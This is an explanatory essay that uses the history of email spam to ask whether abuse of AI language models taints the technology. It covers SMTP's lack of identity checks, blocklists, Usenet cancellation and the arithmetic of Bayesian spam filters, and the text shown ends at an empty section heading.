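# Email Spam and AI Misuse: Does Widespread Abuse Taint a Useful Technology?

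## Email, spam and what it means to say misuse taints a technology

Email spam is bulk mail that its recipients did not ask for, most of it advertising or fraud. Spammers send an estimated 160 billion such messages a day, nearly half of all email traffic, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology. Even so, Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, describe email as one of the oldest internet applications "still in very active use". People complain about spam and blame spammers, and sometimes their mail company, but hardly anyone concludes that email was a mistake.

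Some people now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write and classify messages, to mass-produce fraud and filler. Should that abuse count against AI itself, or does AI deserve the leniency that email got? Email may not have deserved it either. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology treats public acceptance of spam as resignation and traces it partly to weak American legislation. The fact that people put up with spam is poor evidence that email was worth it. The answer depends largely on what in email's design lets spam through, and on what people mean when they say that misuse taints a technology.

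### How a message gets delivered

Suppose Ana, at example.org, writes to Ben, at example.net. Her mail program passes the message to a server run by her employer or mail company. That server looks up the part of Ben's address after the @ sign in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory, to find which machine accepts mail for that domain. It connects to that machine, and the two exchange short commands under the rules of the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) sets out the current version. The sending server gives its own name, an address for error reports, Ben's address, and then the message itself, including the "From" line that Ben will see. If Ben's server replies with the code for "OK", it must then deliver the message or report that it could not. Some messages also pass through intermediate servers, or relays, which accept the mail and repeat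 the same steps with the next machine.

Ben's server needs no prior arrangement with Ana's. Any machine on the internet can find the receiving server and start the exchange, so a stranger can write to a doctor or a shop without first joining the same service, and so can a spammer. Klensin notes that a server may refuse mail for any reason its operator finds sensible, but warns that operators who do so too freely will threaten email's ubiquity, which he counts among the internet's strengths. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, reviewing a history of spam for Jotwell, compared spam to a cancer because it lives on the same mechanisms as ordinary communication, so no one can root it out completely without killing the network.

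SMTP also gives Ben's server no way to tell whether a message with Ana's address really came from her. The sender can type anything into the address for error reports and the "From" line, and the two need not match. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, graded the information a server gets during the exchange by how far it can be trusted. The sending machine's name and the sender's address are "easily and often forged". The recipient's address is trustworthy because the spammer wants the mail to arrive, and so is the numeric network address from which the connection comes.

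SMTP's designers had reasons for leaving out identity checks. When Jon Postel wrote the first version in 1982, the network had so few machines that its participants could recognise one another, according to Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP*, and connections were so slow and unreliable that the main worry was getting the mail through. Even in 2008, Klensin thought it largely misguided to stop people from putting addresses other than their own in the sender fields, because some, such as an assistant writing on a manager's behalf, do so legitimately. Engineers have since built identity checks on top of SMTP, but email ran almost entirely without them for its first two decades.

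*DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999) compared the cost of bulk email with that of paper mail. An American paper mailing cost the sender about $1 per address and bulk email about a hundredth of a cent, so a million letters cost about $1 million and a million emails about $100. Paper advertisers therefore pay for good lists and remove people who are unlikely to be interested. Bulk emailers rarely do this, so any given recipient is very unlikely to want the message.

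Most of the remaining burden falls on the receiving side. In 1999 many users paid by the minute to download their mail, junk included. Lindberg calculated that a 10-kilobyte message sent to 10,000 customers of one internet provider takes up 100 megabytes, so forty such mailings would fill a top-quality disk of the day. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that mail servers came to need more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam. The underlying problem predates email spam. In *On the Junk Mail Problem*, Postel (1975) pointed out that a machine on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, could not selectively refuse raw network messages, so it had to spend processor time examining unwanted ones.

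### What makes a message spam

"Unsolicited bulk mail" is a workable definition of email spam, but it doesn't explain what exactly is wrong with spam. Finn Brunton's *Spam*, a 2013 history of the practice, defines it more broadly as "the use of information technology infrastructure to exploit existing aggregations of human attention". By this definition, spam can appear wherever people have already gathered, including comment threads and search results as well as inboxes.

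The essay in Issues in Science and Technology takes two marks of spam from the book. The first is a violation of salience, in which the sender uses a space for something other than what its users gathered there for. A post promoting penny stocks on a gardening forum is an example, though a forum for penny-stock traders might welcome the same post. The second is a violation of quantity, in which the sender produces so much that it strains the system's capacity.

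Some messages have only one of the two marks of spam, quantity and violated salience. A shop's newsletter may go to a million people, but it belongs in their inboxes if they signed up for it. A single off-topic remark on a mailing list is out of place but puts no strain on servers. An invoice that a fraudster forges for one particular accountant badly violates salience but is not sent in bulk. It is an abuse of email, and possibly a far more expensive one than a million pill advertisements, but it is not spam in this sense, and a defence that looks for bulk will miss it.

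Salience depends on who is reading, so no list of forbidden words can capture it. Brunton describes how researchers learned this from the email of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. American regulators had published the mail of 158 of its senior people, and two computer scientists, Cormack and Lynam, set out to sort it into spam and legitimate messages. Their definition of spam required, among other things, that the sender have "no current relationship with the recipient". They marked many sports-betting announcements, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, and later suspected they had been wrong. Such messages usually are spam in an academic's inbox, but at Enron, a Texan company with a strongly Christian culture, colleagues sent them to each other. The published data often did not show how sender and recipient were connected, and without that the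 researchers could not tell from the text alone whether a stock tip was spam.

### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

What happened with the Enron mail is called a false positive, which is when a person or program wrongly treats a wanted message as spam. A false negative is a spam message that gets through.

The share of spam in the world's email traffic can be very different from the share that people see. If a user is sent 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and a filter moves 485 spam messages and 5 wanted ones to the junk folder, about 3 percent of the 510 messages left in the inbox are spam. The filter's false positives are 1 percent of the wanted mail, and its false negatives are 3 percent of the spam. If 900 of the 1,000 messages had been spam, a filter with the same error rates would have let through 27 spam messages and 99 wanted ones, and more than a fifth of the inbox would be spam.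 A filter therefore has to improve as the share of spam rises just to keep the inbox the same. Around 2013 about 85 percent of email was spam, according to The Nation's *Shelf Life*, but only a fraction of it reached anyone's inbox.

An operator can set the filter to catch most of those last 15 spam messages, but will usually lose more wanted mail by doing so. Losing wanted mail can also do more harm than letting spam through. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes a passage in which the two economists mention both the time people waste wading through advertisements and the important message that went to the junk folder. Deleting an advertisement takes a second or two, but a job offer that nobody sees may be gone for good, so a count of total errors is a poor measure of how good a filter is.

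### Four senses of taint

People who say that misuse taints a technology mean that the misuse counts against the technology itself, as well as against the people responsible for it. They may mean that the technology does more harm than good, that abuse has made people stop trusting it and so made it useless, that it has a bad reputation, or that the people who make or use it share responsibility for the abuse. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

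A town council that bans private fireworks, because the burns and house fires outweigh an evening's fun, has judged that they do net harm. That judgement requires totals for both harm and benefit, and figures about abuse measure only the harm. Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million worldwide. Since the costs cover only the United States and the revenue covers the whole world, the true imbalance was probably worse. *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao 2012), an earlier version of the paper, put society's loss at $100 for every dollar of spammers' profit, at least 100 times the ratio for car pollution and three times the ratio for car theft.

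These numbers make a strong case against spam, but they leave out what people gain from email, so they cannot show that email does more harm than good. Similarly, car theft costs society about $33 for each dollar the thief makes, in the economists' comparison, but people don't cite that as an argument against cars.

Loss of trust works differently, because it can make a technology less useful even when the technology works as well as it ever did. Someone who has had a run of fraudulent phone calls may stop answering unfamiliar numbers and then miss a call from the hospital. Hambridge and Lunde feared this for email, and asked whether a person who found four crates of mail at the letterbox would search through them for the one or two pieces that were not advertising. Spam defences can also damage trust. Klensin warned that servers which discard suspect mail without telling the sender or recipient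 could easily undermine confidence in the whole system, since people had always been able to assume that mail either arrived or came back.

This is probably the easiest of the four claims to check, because losing trust changes what people do. Trust can also be lost by degrees. Constant junk email has made internet users jaded and quick to suspect anything unfamiliar, according to Issues in Science and Technology, but they still use email.

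A technology can get a bad reputation even if it is rarely misused. Skiers wear balaclavas against the cold, but because some robbers wear them too, a customer who walks into a bank in one will alarm the staff, though very few balaclavas are ever worn in a robbery. A technology can also keep a good reputation despite heavy misuse. Email has largely done so through decades of abuse, perhaps because the abuse has its own name, so people say they hate spam rather than email. Unwanted AI-generated material also has its own name, "slop". A reputation is a fact about what people think, so showing that a technology has a bad one does not show that it deserves it.

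People can share responsibility for the misuse of a technology that is plainly worth having. A bartender who keeps serving a customer and watches him pick up his car keys is partly to blame if the customer crashes, but few would conclude that there should be no bars. Lindberg made similar judgments about mail administrators. If a spammer in the United States sends mail to other Americans through a relay in Sweden, the owner of the Swedish machine is an innocent party whose service the spammer has stolen. But some organisations remove the lines in their outgoing mail that show which internal machine it came from. Lindberg thought this acceptable if they either traced any internal spammer themselves or accepted that others would hold them responsible for what the spammer did.

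On this approach, blame depends on what each party could have known and prevented. The engineers of 1982 deserve fairly little, because they built for a network whose members could recognise one another. An administrator who had read Lindberg's advice in 1999 and still left a relay open to anyone would deserve more.

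## 1978 to 2002: social rules fail and server operators start blocking

In 1978 the people who ran the ARPANET dealt with a mass advertiser by telephoning his boss. Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted to show people on the American west coast a new machine, the DECSYSTEM-20. DEC staff typed in the west coast addresses from the network's printed user directory, and on 3 May Thuerk's colleague Carl Gartley sent some 400 people an invitation to presentations in Los Angeles and San Mateo. The mail program took only 320 addresses and the rest ended up in the body of the message, so DEC had to resend it to the people it had missed.

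Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who later interviewed Thuerk, published the message and some of the replies in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*. Thuerk had warned his boss to expect complaints, but not on the scale that followed. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, phoned his boss and issued a notice calling the message "a flagrant violation" of the rule that the ARPANET was for official government business.

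Users disagreed about whether the DEC message was wrong, and why. Jake Feinler of the network's information centre thought it unfair that the few companies with access could advertise to a select market while their rivals could not. Mark Crispin at Stanford called it an abuse of the directory, though he would have welcomed a more technical notice about DEC's products. Richard Stallman, who later founded the free software movement, at first saw no harm in it, since he already got dull mail about newborn babies. After someone forwarded him the message, he decided that nobody should be allowed to send a header that long. Crispin also imagined junk mail on a network open to the public, and the only remedy he could think of was the delete command.

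Templeton thinks the reaction probably kept the problem from recurring for many years. That is plausible, but other factors helped a lot. The network's managers knew who had sent the message and whom to call, and DEC would not want to lose its access. The rule against advertising also outlived the ARPANET, since the National Science Foundation kept a similar one for its own network, NSFNET, until 1995.

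### The green card posting

Usenet was a collection of public discussion groups, each on its own subject, spread over many independently owned servers. Each user connected to one server, and the servers copied new postings to one another. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, a married couple who practised immigration law in Phoenix, hired a programmer to advertise their services on Usenet, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020). They offered help with the "green card lottery", a government draw for American residence permits. Usenet let an author list several groups on a single posting, which most reading software would show only once. The lawyers' script made a separate posting in each group instead, so someone who followed ten groups saw the advertisement ten times.

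Accounts of how many newsgroups received the advertisement range from about 5,000 to more than 6,000. The lower figures come from people close to the event. In a notice circulated in *Green Card Ad file (long!)* (Burk, 1994), Internet Direct, the lawyers' provider, told its customers that the advertisement had gone to the "almost 5,000 newsgroups" available from its site. That same week, *In the matter of advertisements and lawsuits* (Herbert, 1994) gave the number of postings as "5000-odd". An August opinion piece for the San Francisco Chronicle (1994) gave 6,000, and Techdirt gives 5,500. About 5,000 is the best-supported number, though some of the difference may be real because each server's owner chose which groups to carry and Usenet had no single total.

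Usenet readers retaliated by sending Internet Direct more than 100 megabytes of mail. The load on its machines rose to five times its previous peak, which slowed the service for uninvolved customers. The provider disabled Canter and Siegel's accounts. Its user agreement forbade advertising without written consent, but the lawyers had never returned their copy, and they threatened to sue for $250,000 if the provider blocked their mail. According to Herbert, another provider, Netcom, had already closed the firm's accounts for doing the same thing.

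None of this stopped them, and in June they posted another advertisement to about 1,000 groups. A programmer named Arnt Gulbrandsen wrote software that deleted the copies within minutes. Tech Monitor reported that Siegel told an interviewer the first posting had drawn 20,000 to 30,000 expressions of interest and that the couple would set up an internet marketing agency. The opinion piece in the Chronicle put the number of protesters at over 30,000, but nobody seems to have checked either figure.

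The couple also wrote a book, *How to Make a Fortune on the Information Superhighway*, in which they claimed to have made $100,000 from one night's work. If that is true, and clients paid the $99 fee that Living Internet's *Usenet Commercialism History* mentions, the money came from about a thousand customers. Shame does little to deter a sender who can make that much from a thousand buyers while ignoring tens of thousands of angry strangers.

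In the book they described what they had done as advertising and defended it as free speech. They denied that Usenet was a community whose customs could bind them, and argued that U.S. law took precedence over its "perceived behavior codes". The editor Jim Thomas, reviewing the book for Computer underground Digest (1995), objected that they wrote as if one "simple, commercial message" had upset people, and never acknowledged that the offence was the mass, indiscriminate posting. He compared it to throwing flyers onto someone's lawn over and over. Thomas was openly hostile, but his distinction is right, because a right to speak doesn't settle how many copies of a message other people must store.

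Public shaming also tended to hurt the wrong person. In 1995 Sue Giles, who sold a binder for family medical records, hired Canter and Siegel to advertise it because their book made them look like experts. A newsgroup moderator who called the number in the advertisement gathered that they had charged around $1,000. The provider received roughly 3,500 messages about the advertisement, and Giles felt the campaign had damaged her product's reputation.

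Washington Technology's *Death of a Culture?* (1994) described a spirit of selflessness giving way to profit as more people came online. Companies had also begun selling internet access, so a customer expelled by one provider could sign up with another. In 1995, NSFNET lifted its ban on commercial traffic, which removed another deterrent to advertisers.

### Open relays and the first blocklist

Angry users could complain, but mail server owners could refuse messages. To do that, they needed to know which senders to block, and open relays made this difficult.

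An open relay is a mail server that forwards mail from anyone to anyone. A spammer could send it one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay's owner would pay for delivering it to all of them. The messages would arrive from the relay's address rather than the spammer's. To prevent this, Ana's server at example.org should accept mail from Ana to anybody and from anybody to Ana, but refuse to forward a stranger's message to Ben at example.net. This rule caused problems for Ana when she travelled, because her server could not identify her if she connected through a hotel's network. Servers later solved this by requiring a password.

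In 1997 the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began keeping a list of network addresses that had sent them spam or otherwise misbehaved (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). They first distributed it as a feed for routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. A router that used the feed dropped everything from a listed address, including web traffic, and the list became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL). Many administrators wanted to refuse only mail, so Rand and Vixie put the list into the Domain Name System, which every mail server could already query. Other people soon published blocklists in the same form.

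Suppose a machine at the address 192.0.2.99 connects to Ben's server, which subscribes to a list called bad.example.com. Ben's server reverses the order of the four numbers and adds the name of the list, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. It reverses the numbers because domain names put the most specific part first, while network addresses put it last. The server then looks up this name as it would any other domain.

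If the list's operator has listed the address, the name exists and the answer is a dummy address, conventionally 127.0.0.2. Ben's server checks only whether there is an answer. It can also fetch a line of text stored under the same name that gives the reason for the listing, and include it in its refusal so that an innocent sender can find out what happened. If the address isn't on the list, the name doesn't exist. The server then tries the next list it subscribes to, and accepts the connection if none of them has an entry. Some servers don't refuse outright, and instead count a listing toward a score for the message.

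A server can do all this before it receives the text of the message, so refusing the message uses almost no resources. The lookup also relies on the connecting machine's address, which, as Lindberg pointed out, is one of the few things in the exchange that a spammer can't easily forge.

Lists differed in how they added addresses. Julian Haight's SpamCop relied on users to forward their spam. Its software identified the machine that had sent each message, complained to the provider responsible and listed addresses that drew enough reports. A listing lapsed when the reports stopped. Spamhaus, which Steve Linford founded in 1998, had investigators who tied addresses to known spammers. An O'Reilly book chapter describes Linford as an early advocate of listing the providers that spammers used. In 1998 he wrote that the anti-spam movement could end spam by "stuffing a terabyte of complaints up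 every ISP that gives you connectivity".

### What the lists achieved

Owners of open relays now had a reason to close them. RIPE, the forum of European network operators, warned providers that soon few servers would exchange mail with an open relay. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports five surveys of how many servers still relayed mail for strangers. Each survey took 500 mail servers from the addresses on the mailing lists of Hoffman's organisation. His program connected to each server as a stranger and asked it to pass a message to an outside address. The share of servers that delivered the message fell from 51.8 percent in January 1998 to 36.4 percent that July, 17.6 percent in July 1999, 6.4 percent in January 2001 and 0.4 percent, or 2 servers, in August 2002.

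Blocklists probably deserve a good part of the credit, but owners of abused relays were already losing time and money to complaints, and makers of mail software were adding the controls that buyers wanted.

Spam kept rising anyway, and Hoffman concluded that its amount was unrelated to the number of open relays. His figures don't quite show that, since spam might have risen even faster if half of all servers had stayed open, but they do show that closing nearly all the relays was not enough. A spammer needs only a few, and if there had been a million mail servers in 2002, the 0.4 percent still open would have been 4,000. By 2003 some spammers were also using worms to take over strangers' computers and send mail from them, and a list of badly run servers does little to stop mail from a home computer that nobody has reported yet.

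### Who else got blocked

Levine explains that one blocklist entry can cover 256 neighbouring addresses. If a spammer rents one of them, a dentist whose mail server uses another can have her mail blocked too. Some operators blocked innocent customers deliberately, hoping they would press their provider to remove the spammer. In *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam* (2003), Templeton reported that some lists had blocked entire providers and even countries, and that almost everyone who ran a mail server seemed to have a story about being listed and struggling to get off.

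Automation made mistakes easier. A list called ORBS tested servers for open relaying and listed those that failed. According to notes of a Harvard class published by the Berkman Center, the university's internet research institute, ORBS had labelled the centre itself a spammer. Vixie, a guest at the class, explained that ORBS added insecure relays automatically and without notice. Many server owners subscribed to both ORBS and the RBL, because adding a second list took very little work. The organisation behind the RBL disliked ORBS's methods so much that in August 1999 it listed ORBS's own servers.

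Levine also warns that an administrator who uses a list gives its maintainer partial control of the server, and that the maintainer's policies can change. Some operators who wanted to shut down a list marked every address on the internet as listed, so servers still consulting it would have refused all their mail. Levine therefore advises subscribers to test regularly that a list includes an address that must always be on it and excludes one that never should be.

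Some senders on the blocklists went to court. The polling company Harris Interactive sued the organisation behind the RBL in 2000, along with several providers that used the list, and later dropped the case. ORBS closed in 2001 after a lawsuit in New Zealand. In 2006 an American court ordered Spamhaus, which was then based in Britain and had stopped defending the case, to pay $11.7 million to a bulk mailer called e360. Years of appeals reduced the award to $3.

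Blocklist operators replied that they only published an opinion, and that each server's owner decided whether to act on it, as the owner of any private machine may. This is a good answer to a sender who claims a right to other people's equipment, but a weaker one to ordinary users of a large provider, who didn't choose the list, probably don't know it exists and never hear about the job offer that was blocked because of it. When something went wrong, the list's operator could blame the administrator, and the administrator could blame the list. *The Spam Problem*, a critique of these systems, complained of "invisible authorities".

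In eWeek's *A Bounty on Spammers*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig granted that the "spam vigilantes" had pure motives but thought they were making email worse by closing the open system that had made it valuable. Templeton, who had spent years on the problem, was struck by how quickly people dropped their principles. People who would never blame a provider for its customers' websites now wanted to blacklist all its innocent users over one spammer. Even so, they blamed careless providers and relay owners, and they wanted email to be run better.

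### Recognising the same message twice

Other defenders looked for repetition, since a spammer has to send nearly the same message to many people. Vipul's Razor let the first recipients report a message to a central server. The software reduced it to a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, and other people's mail programs could check whether a new message had the same code. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, or DCC, counted how many times participating servers had seen each fingerprint. A message with a high count was bulk mail, but recipients might have asked for it, so DCC's users had to exempt the newsletters they wanted. Spammers responded by adding random text to each copy, so the fingerprints had to ignore small differences.

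Templeton considered such systems reasonably effective, with few false positives if their operators were careful. Large providers could also spot repeated messages on their own, because any big mailing was bound to reach many of their customers, but they sometimes made serious mistakes. America Online once blocked Harvard's acceptance letters, which were sent in bulk but very much wanted by their recipients. Such mistakes were one reason to look at the words of a message as well, which learning filters were starting to do.

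### Why Usenet fared worse

An email server could protect its own users, but Usenet readers had much less protection because each posting went to the whole group. Every server that carried the group received a copy, which its owner paid to store. A reader could hide postings by particular authors, but everyone else still saw them, and the conversation suffered when other people replied to the junk or left.

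Usenet's main defence was the cancel message, which told servers to delete an earlier posting. It was meant for authors who wanted to delete their own postings, but servers generally didn't verify who had sent it, so volunteers began using it to cancel other people's spam. Many users hated the idea, with good reason, since anyone could silence an opponent in the same way. By 2003, Templeton wrote, people found that they couldn't use Usenet without these cancellations.

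The volunteers tried to answer the charge of censorship by ignoring what a posting was about. To calculate their measure, the Breidbart Index, they took the square root of the number of groups each separate copy of a message was posted to, then added the results. By convention they cancelled a message once its total passed 20 within 45 days. Someone who sent a single posting to 100 groups would score 10, while someone who posted separately in each of those groups would score 100. Canter and Siegel would have scored about 5,000. Because the index measured only quantity, the volunteers left each group to judge relevance and did not cancel a lone off-topic advertisement, however unwelcome.

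Cancelling spam depended on volunteers continuing indefinitely, and it did not stop providers from letting spammers post. In 1998 about forty volunteers stopped cancelling to put pressure on the providers, without success. The harshest sanction was the "Usenet death penalty", under which administrators cancelled every post from a provider's users, including innocent ones. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (2000) reports that administrators threatened it in January 2000 against the cable company @Home, where spammers were using the network to hide behind other customers' addresses.

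Living Internet says that commercial messages made some newsgroups "almost unusable", which is good evidence that spam drove people away from those groups, but nobody seems to have measured how much of Usenet's overall decline it caused. Usenet also faced competition from web forums and later social networks, which were easier to use and had owners who could remove junk. People also posted large files to Usenet, which made it expensive to carry, and providers began to drop it. Email had at least as much spam and kept its users, so spam alone can't explain the decline. Usenet was also easier to leave, because someone in a gardening newsgroup could move to a web forum and lose very little, while someone who gave up email would lose touch with everyone who had the address.

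Google Groups, which had been one of the main ways to read Usenet on the web, stopped carrying new Usenet posts in February 2024. Google said that people had moved to social media and web forums, and that much of what remained was file sharing and spam.

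## 1998 to 2005: filters that learn from the words in a message

The first programs to judge mail by its wording followed handwritten rules. A rule might send any message containing "Viagra", "FREE Offer" or "unsubscribe" to the junk folder. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), an explainer for computer administrators, describes two problems with such rules. People sometimes use these words in ordinary mail, and spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

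In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months on such rules. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam, with 1.2 percent false positives. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and he lost more wanted mail as he made the rules stricter.

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that hand-written rules need skilled users to keep adjusting them as spam changes. Rules also tend to give a yes or no with no measure of confidence, so a user can't require near certainty before a message goes to the junk folder. Some filters, such as SpamAssassin, instead added up points for suspicious features. Graham complained that nobody, including the filter's developer, could say how many points the word "sex" should get.

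### Learning from sorted mail

Sahami and colleagues, of Stanford University and Microsoft, started with mail that people had already sorted into junk and legitimate. Their program used this mail to estimate how strongly each feature of a message indicated junk. Such a program is called a Bayesian filter, after Thomas Bayes, who worked out in the 1750s how to revise a probability given new evidence.

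Their first test used 1,789 messages, of which 1,578 were junk. They trained the filter on the earliest 1,538 and tested it on the remaining 251. Using words alone, it caught 94.3 percent of the junk but misfiled 6.6 percent of the legitimate mail. The researchers then added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other clues, such as whether the message had arrived at night and how much of the subject line consisted of symbols. With these, the filter caught 98.3 percent of the junk and misfiled no legitimate mail.

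These messages came from folders that people had kept, so the legitimate ones didn't include mail that users read once and delete. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a filter on a year of one person's mail, 2,593 messages, and ran it on the following week's mail. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 legitimate ones, or 1.7 percent. One of the three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories that weren't very important to the user. The researchers thought this was good enough for commercial products.

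Some of their hand-picked clues became less reliable over time. They had observed that junk almost never came from .edu addresses and seldom had attachments. Brunton points out that spammers later forged or hijacked university addresses, and that many of them attached viruses.

Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented a similar filter at the same conference in 1998. They called it SpamCop, though it was unrelated to Julian Haight's reporting service of the same name. They trained it on only 160 spam messages and 466 wanted ones, and it caught 92 percent of spam with 1.16 percent false positives.

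### Graham's method

Graham had read neither paper when he published his essay in August 2002. He started with about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 wanted ones. His program split every message, including its technical headers and hidden formatting code, into words and counted how often each word occurred in each group.

The program then calculated a spam probability for each word by dividing the word's rate in spam by the sum of its rates in spam and in wanted mail. In an article that December, Graham (2002) gave the example of "cash". If the word occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 wanted ones, the two rates are 0.2 and 0.006, and its spam probability is 0.2 / 0.206, or 0.971.

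This is Bayes' rule with one simplification. The full rule also weights the two rates by the shares of spam and wanted mail the user receives. Graham's own share of spam changed so much from hour to hour that he thought it worthless as a guide, so he assumed equal amounts of each, which cancels the weights.

He made further adjustments by trial and error, mostly to protect wanted mail. He counted each appearance in wanted mail twice, which would lower the score for "cash" from 0.971 to 0.943. A word found only in spam got 0.99 rather than 1, and a word found only in wanted mail got 0.01 rather than 0. A word found in neither pile got 0.4, because spammers reuse the same words and an unfamiliar one is probably not a sign of spam.

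When a new message arrives, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 in either direction and combines them:

p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

If p is above 0.9, the program treats the message as spam.

Suppose a message has only three telling words, with spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. Their product is 0.171. The product of the opposite probabilities, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, is 0.004. The probability p that the message is spam is therefore 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.004), or about 0.98, so the filter sends it to the junk folder.

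The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. A word at 0.95 is 19 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, a word at 0.90 is 9 times as common, and a word at 0.20 is a quarter as common. Multiplying these gives odds of about 43 to 1 that the message is spam. Now suppose the message also contains "Lisp", a programming language that Graham's correspondents often mentioned and spammers never did. Its probability of 0.01 divides the odds by 99, so p falls to about 0.30 and the message reaches the inbox. A list of banned words can't offset suspicious words in this way because it contains only evidence against a message.

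The multiplication wrongly assumes that each word is separate evidence. Graham scored "sex" at 0.97 and "sexy" at 0.99, and calculated that a message with both had a 99.97 percent chance of being spam. But someone who writes one of these words is more likely to write the other, so the second adds less evidence than the formula implies. For the same reason, Sahami and colleagues did not trust the exact probabilities, and sent a message to junk only if its score was above 99.9 percent. A filter can still sort mail well when its probabilities are too extreme. Graham found that few messages scored near the middle, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

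Counting words turned up clues that a person would be unlikely to think of. The code for bright red text, "ff0000", was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, and "describe" never appeared in Graham's 4,000 spam messages. Some words affected scores by coincidence. One unusual spam scored 0.9027, barely above the spam threshold, partly because it contained "republic", which Graham mostly saw in Nigerian money scams. Another got through because it was full of programming terms and included "morris", the name of a good friend of Graham's.

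### How many lost messages are too many

In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham asked why everyone wasn't already using Bayesian filtering if people had known about it since 1998. He attributed this to false positives. Pantel and Lin had reported a false positive rate of 1.16 percent, while his own filter had caught 99.5 percent of spam with a rate of "less than .03%".

Someone who gets 30 wanted messages a day would lose about one every three days at Pantel and Lin's rate, and three or four a year at 0.03 percent. Few people would accept the higher rate without checking their junk folder, and having to check it defeats the purpose of a filter. Graham also thought that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking what the filter has caught.

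The 0.03 percent figure is uncertain, though. Graham had seen no false positives in about 4,000 wanted messages, and 0.03 percent is roughly what the rate would have been if the next one had been marked as spam. Zero errors in 4,000 is compatible with a true rate of more than 0.07 percent. By January 2003 he had counted five errors in about 7,740 messages, or 0.06 percent, and he warned against trusting that number either. But even 0.06 percent is about a twentieth of Pantel and Lin's rate.

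Graham had not tried to reproduce their result, but suggested five reasons for the gap. They had trained on very little mail and ignored the headers, the omission he thought mattered most. They had reduced words to their roots, so that "mailing" and "mailed" counted as the same word. They had used every word in a message, so the harmless words in a long, chatty spam could outweigh its sales pitch. And they had not weighted the calculation in favour of wanted mail.

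Graham's results were also not unique to his own inbox. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), John Graham-Cumming trained a standard Bayesian filter on a public collection of mail, then ran 10,075 of his own messages through it while it continued to learn from its own classifications. It caught 99.80 percent of the spam and misclassified 0.06 percent of the wanted mail as spam. But Graham-Cumming also wrote spam filters for a living, and his mail was probably no more typical than Graham's.

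Brunton explains why ordinary users would find it hard to match these rates. Graham read thousands of spam messages, corrected his filter's mistakes and had an unusual vocabulary. Someone who sends sales offers for work, deletes spam without marking it as such, or shares one filter with a whole organisation will get worse results.

The errors were often fairly harmless. Two of Graham's five were newsletters from companies he had bought from, one was a notice of a delayed order and one was a party reminder. The worst was a message from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals, which made it look like a Nigerian scam. Graham contrasted learning filters, which tend to lose mail that reads like spam, with blocklists, which lose mail from people who happened to choose the wrong internet provider.

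False positives were probably not the only reason the idea took off in 2002 and not in 1998. In December 2002, Graham wrote that spam had simply grown bad enough for people to take it seriously. The form of his essay also helped. According to Brunton, it was a chatty piece with working code, aimed at programmers who liked to improve things, while the earlier work had appeared as workshop papers. Within days, volunteers were testing bogofilter, a filter based on the essay. One of them, Tim Peters, complained that Graham had pulled his formulas "out of thin air", and he worked through the mathematics for the others. By December there were more than 30 such filters, including ones from Apple and Microsoft's MSN.

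### A different filter for each person

Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail. A mail program would have two delete buttons, one for ordinary messages and one for spam, and the filter would learn from which one the user pressed. Each person could then define spam for themselves, and a filter trained this way would have let through the Enron stock tips that puzzled the researchers.

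Training each filter on its user's own mail also made spam filters harder to evade. If everyone uses the same filter, a spammer can install a copy and rewrite a message until it passes. Graham mentions a company that already offered to test mailings against SpamAssassin. When people's filters differ, a message that passes one may fail the next, and the spammer has to send real mail to find out.

Personal filters depended on people training them. Graham estimated that as few as 15 people in a million responded to a spam message, and he suspected that these were the people least likely to train a filter. As long as they kept seeing spam, spammers would keep sending it to everyone. He therefore urged America Online and Microsoft to give new users a filter already trained on all their customers' mail. This was sensible, but it again gave spammers a single filter to beat, at least until each person's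 filter had learned enough to differ from the rest. Large mail companies later relied heavily on what they learned from all their users together.

Graham also hoped filters would destroy spammers' income. One spammer had told a newspaper that he charged $22,000 to mail his whole list of 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses a hundredfold, Graham reasoned, the service would be worth $220, which probably wouldn't cover its costs.

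### Misspellings, pictures and stolen novels

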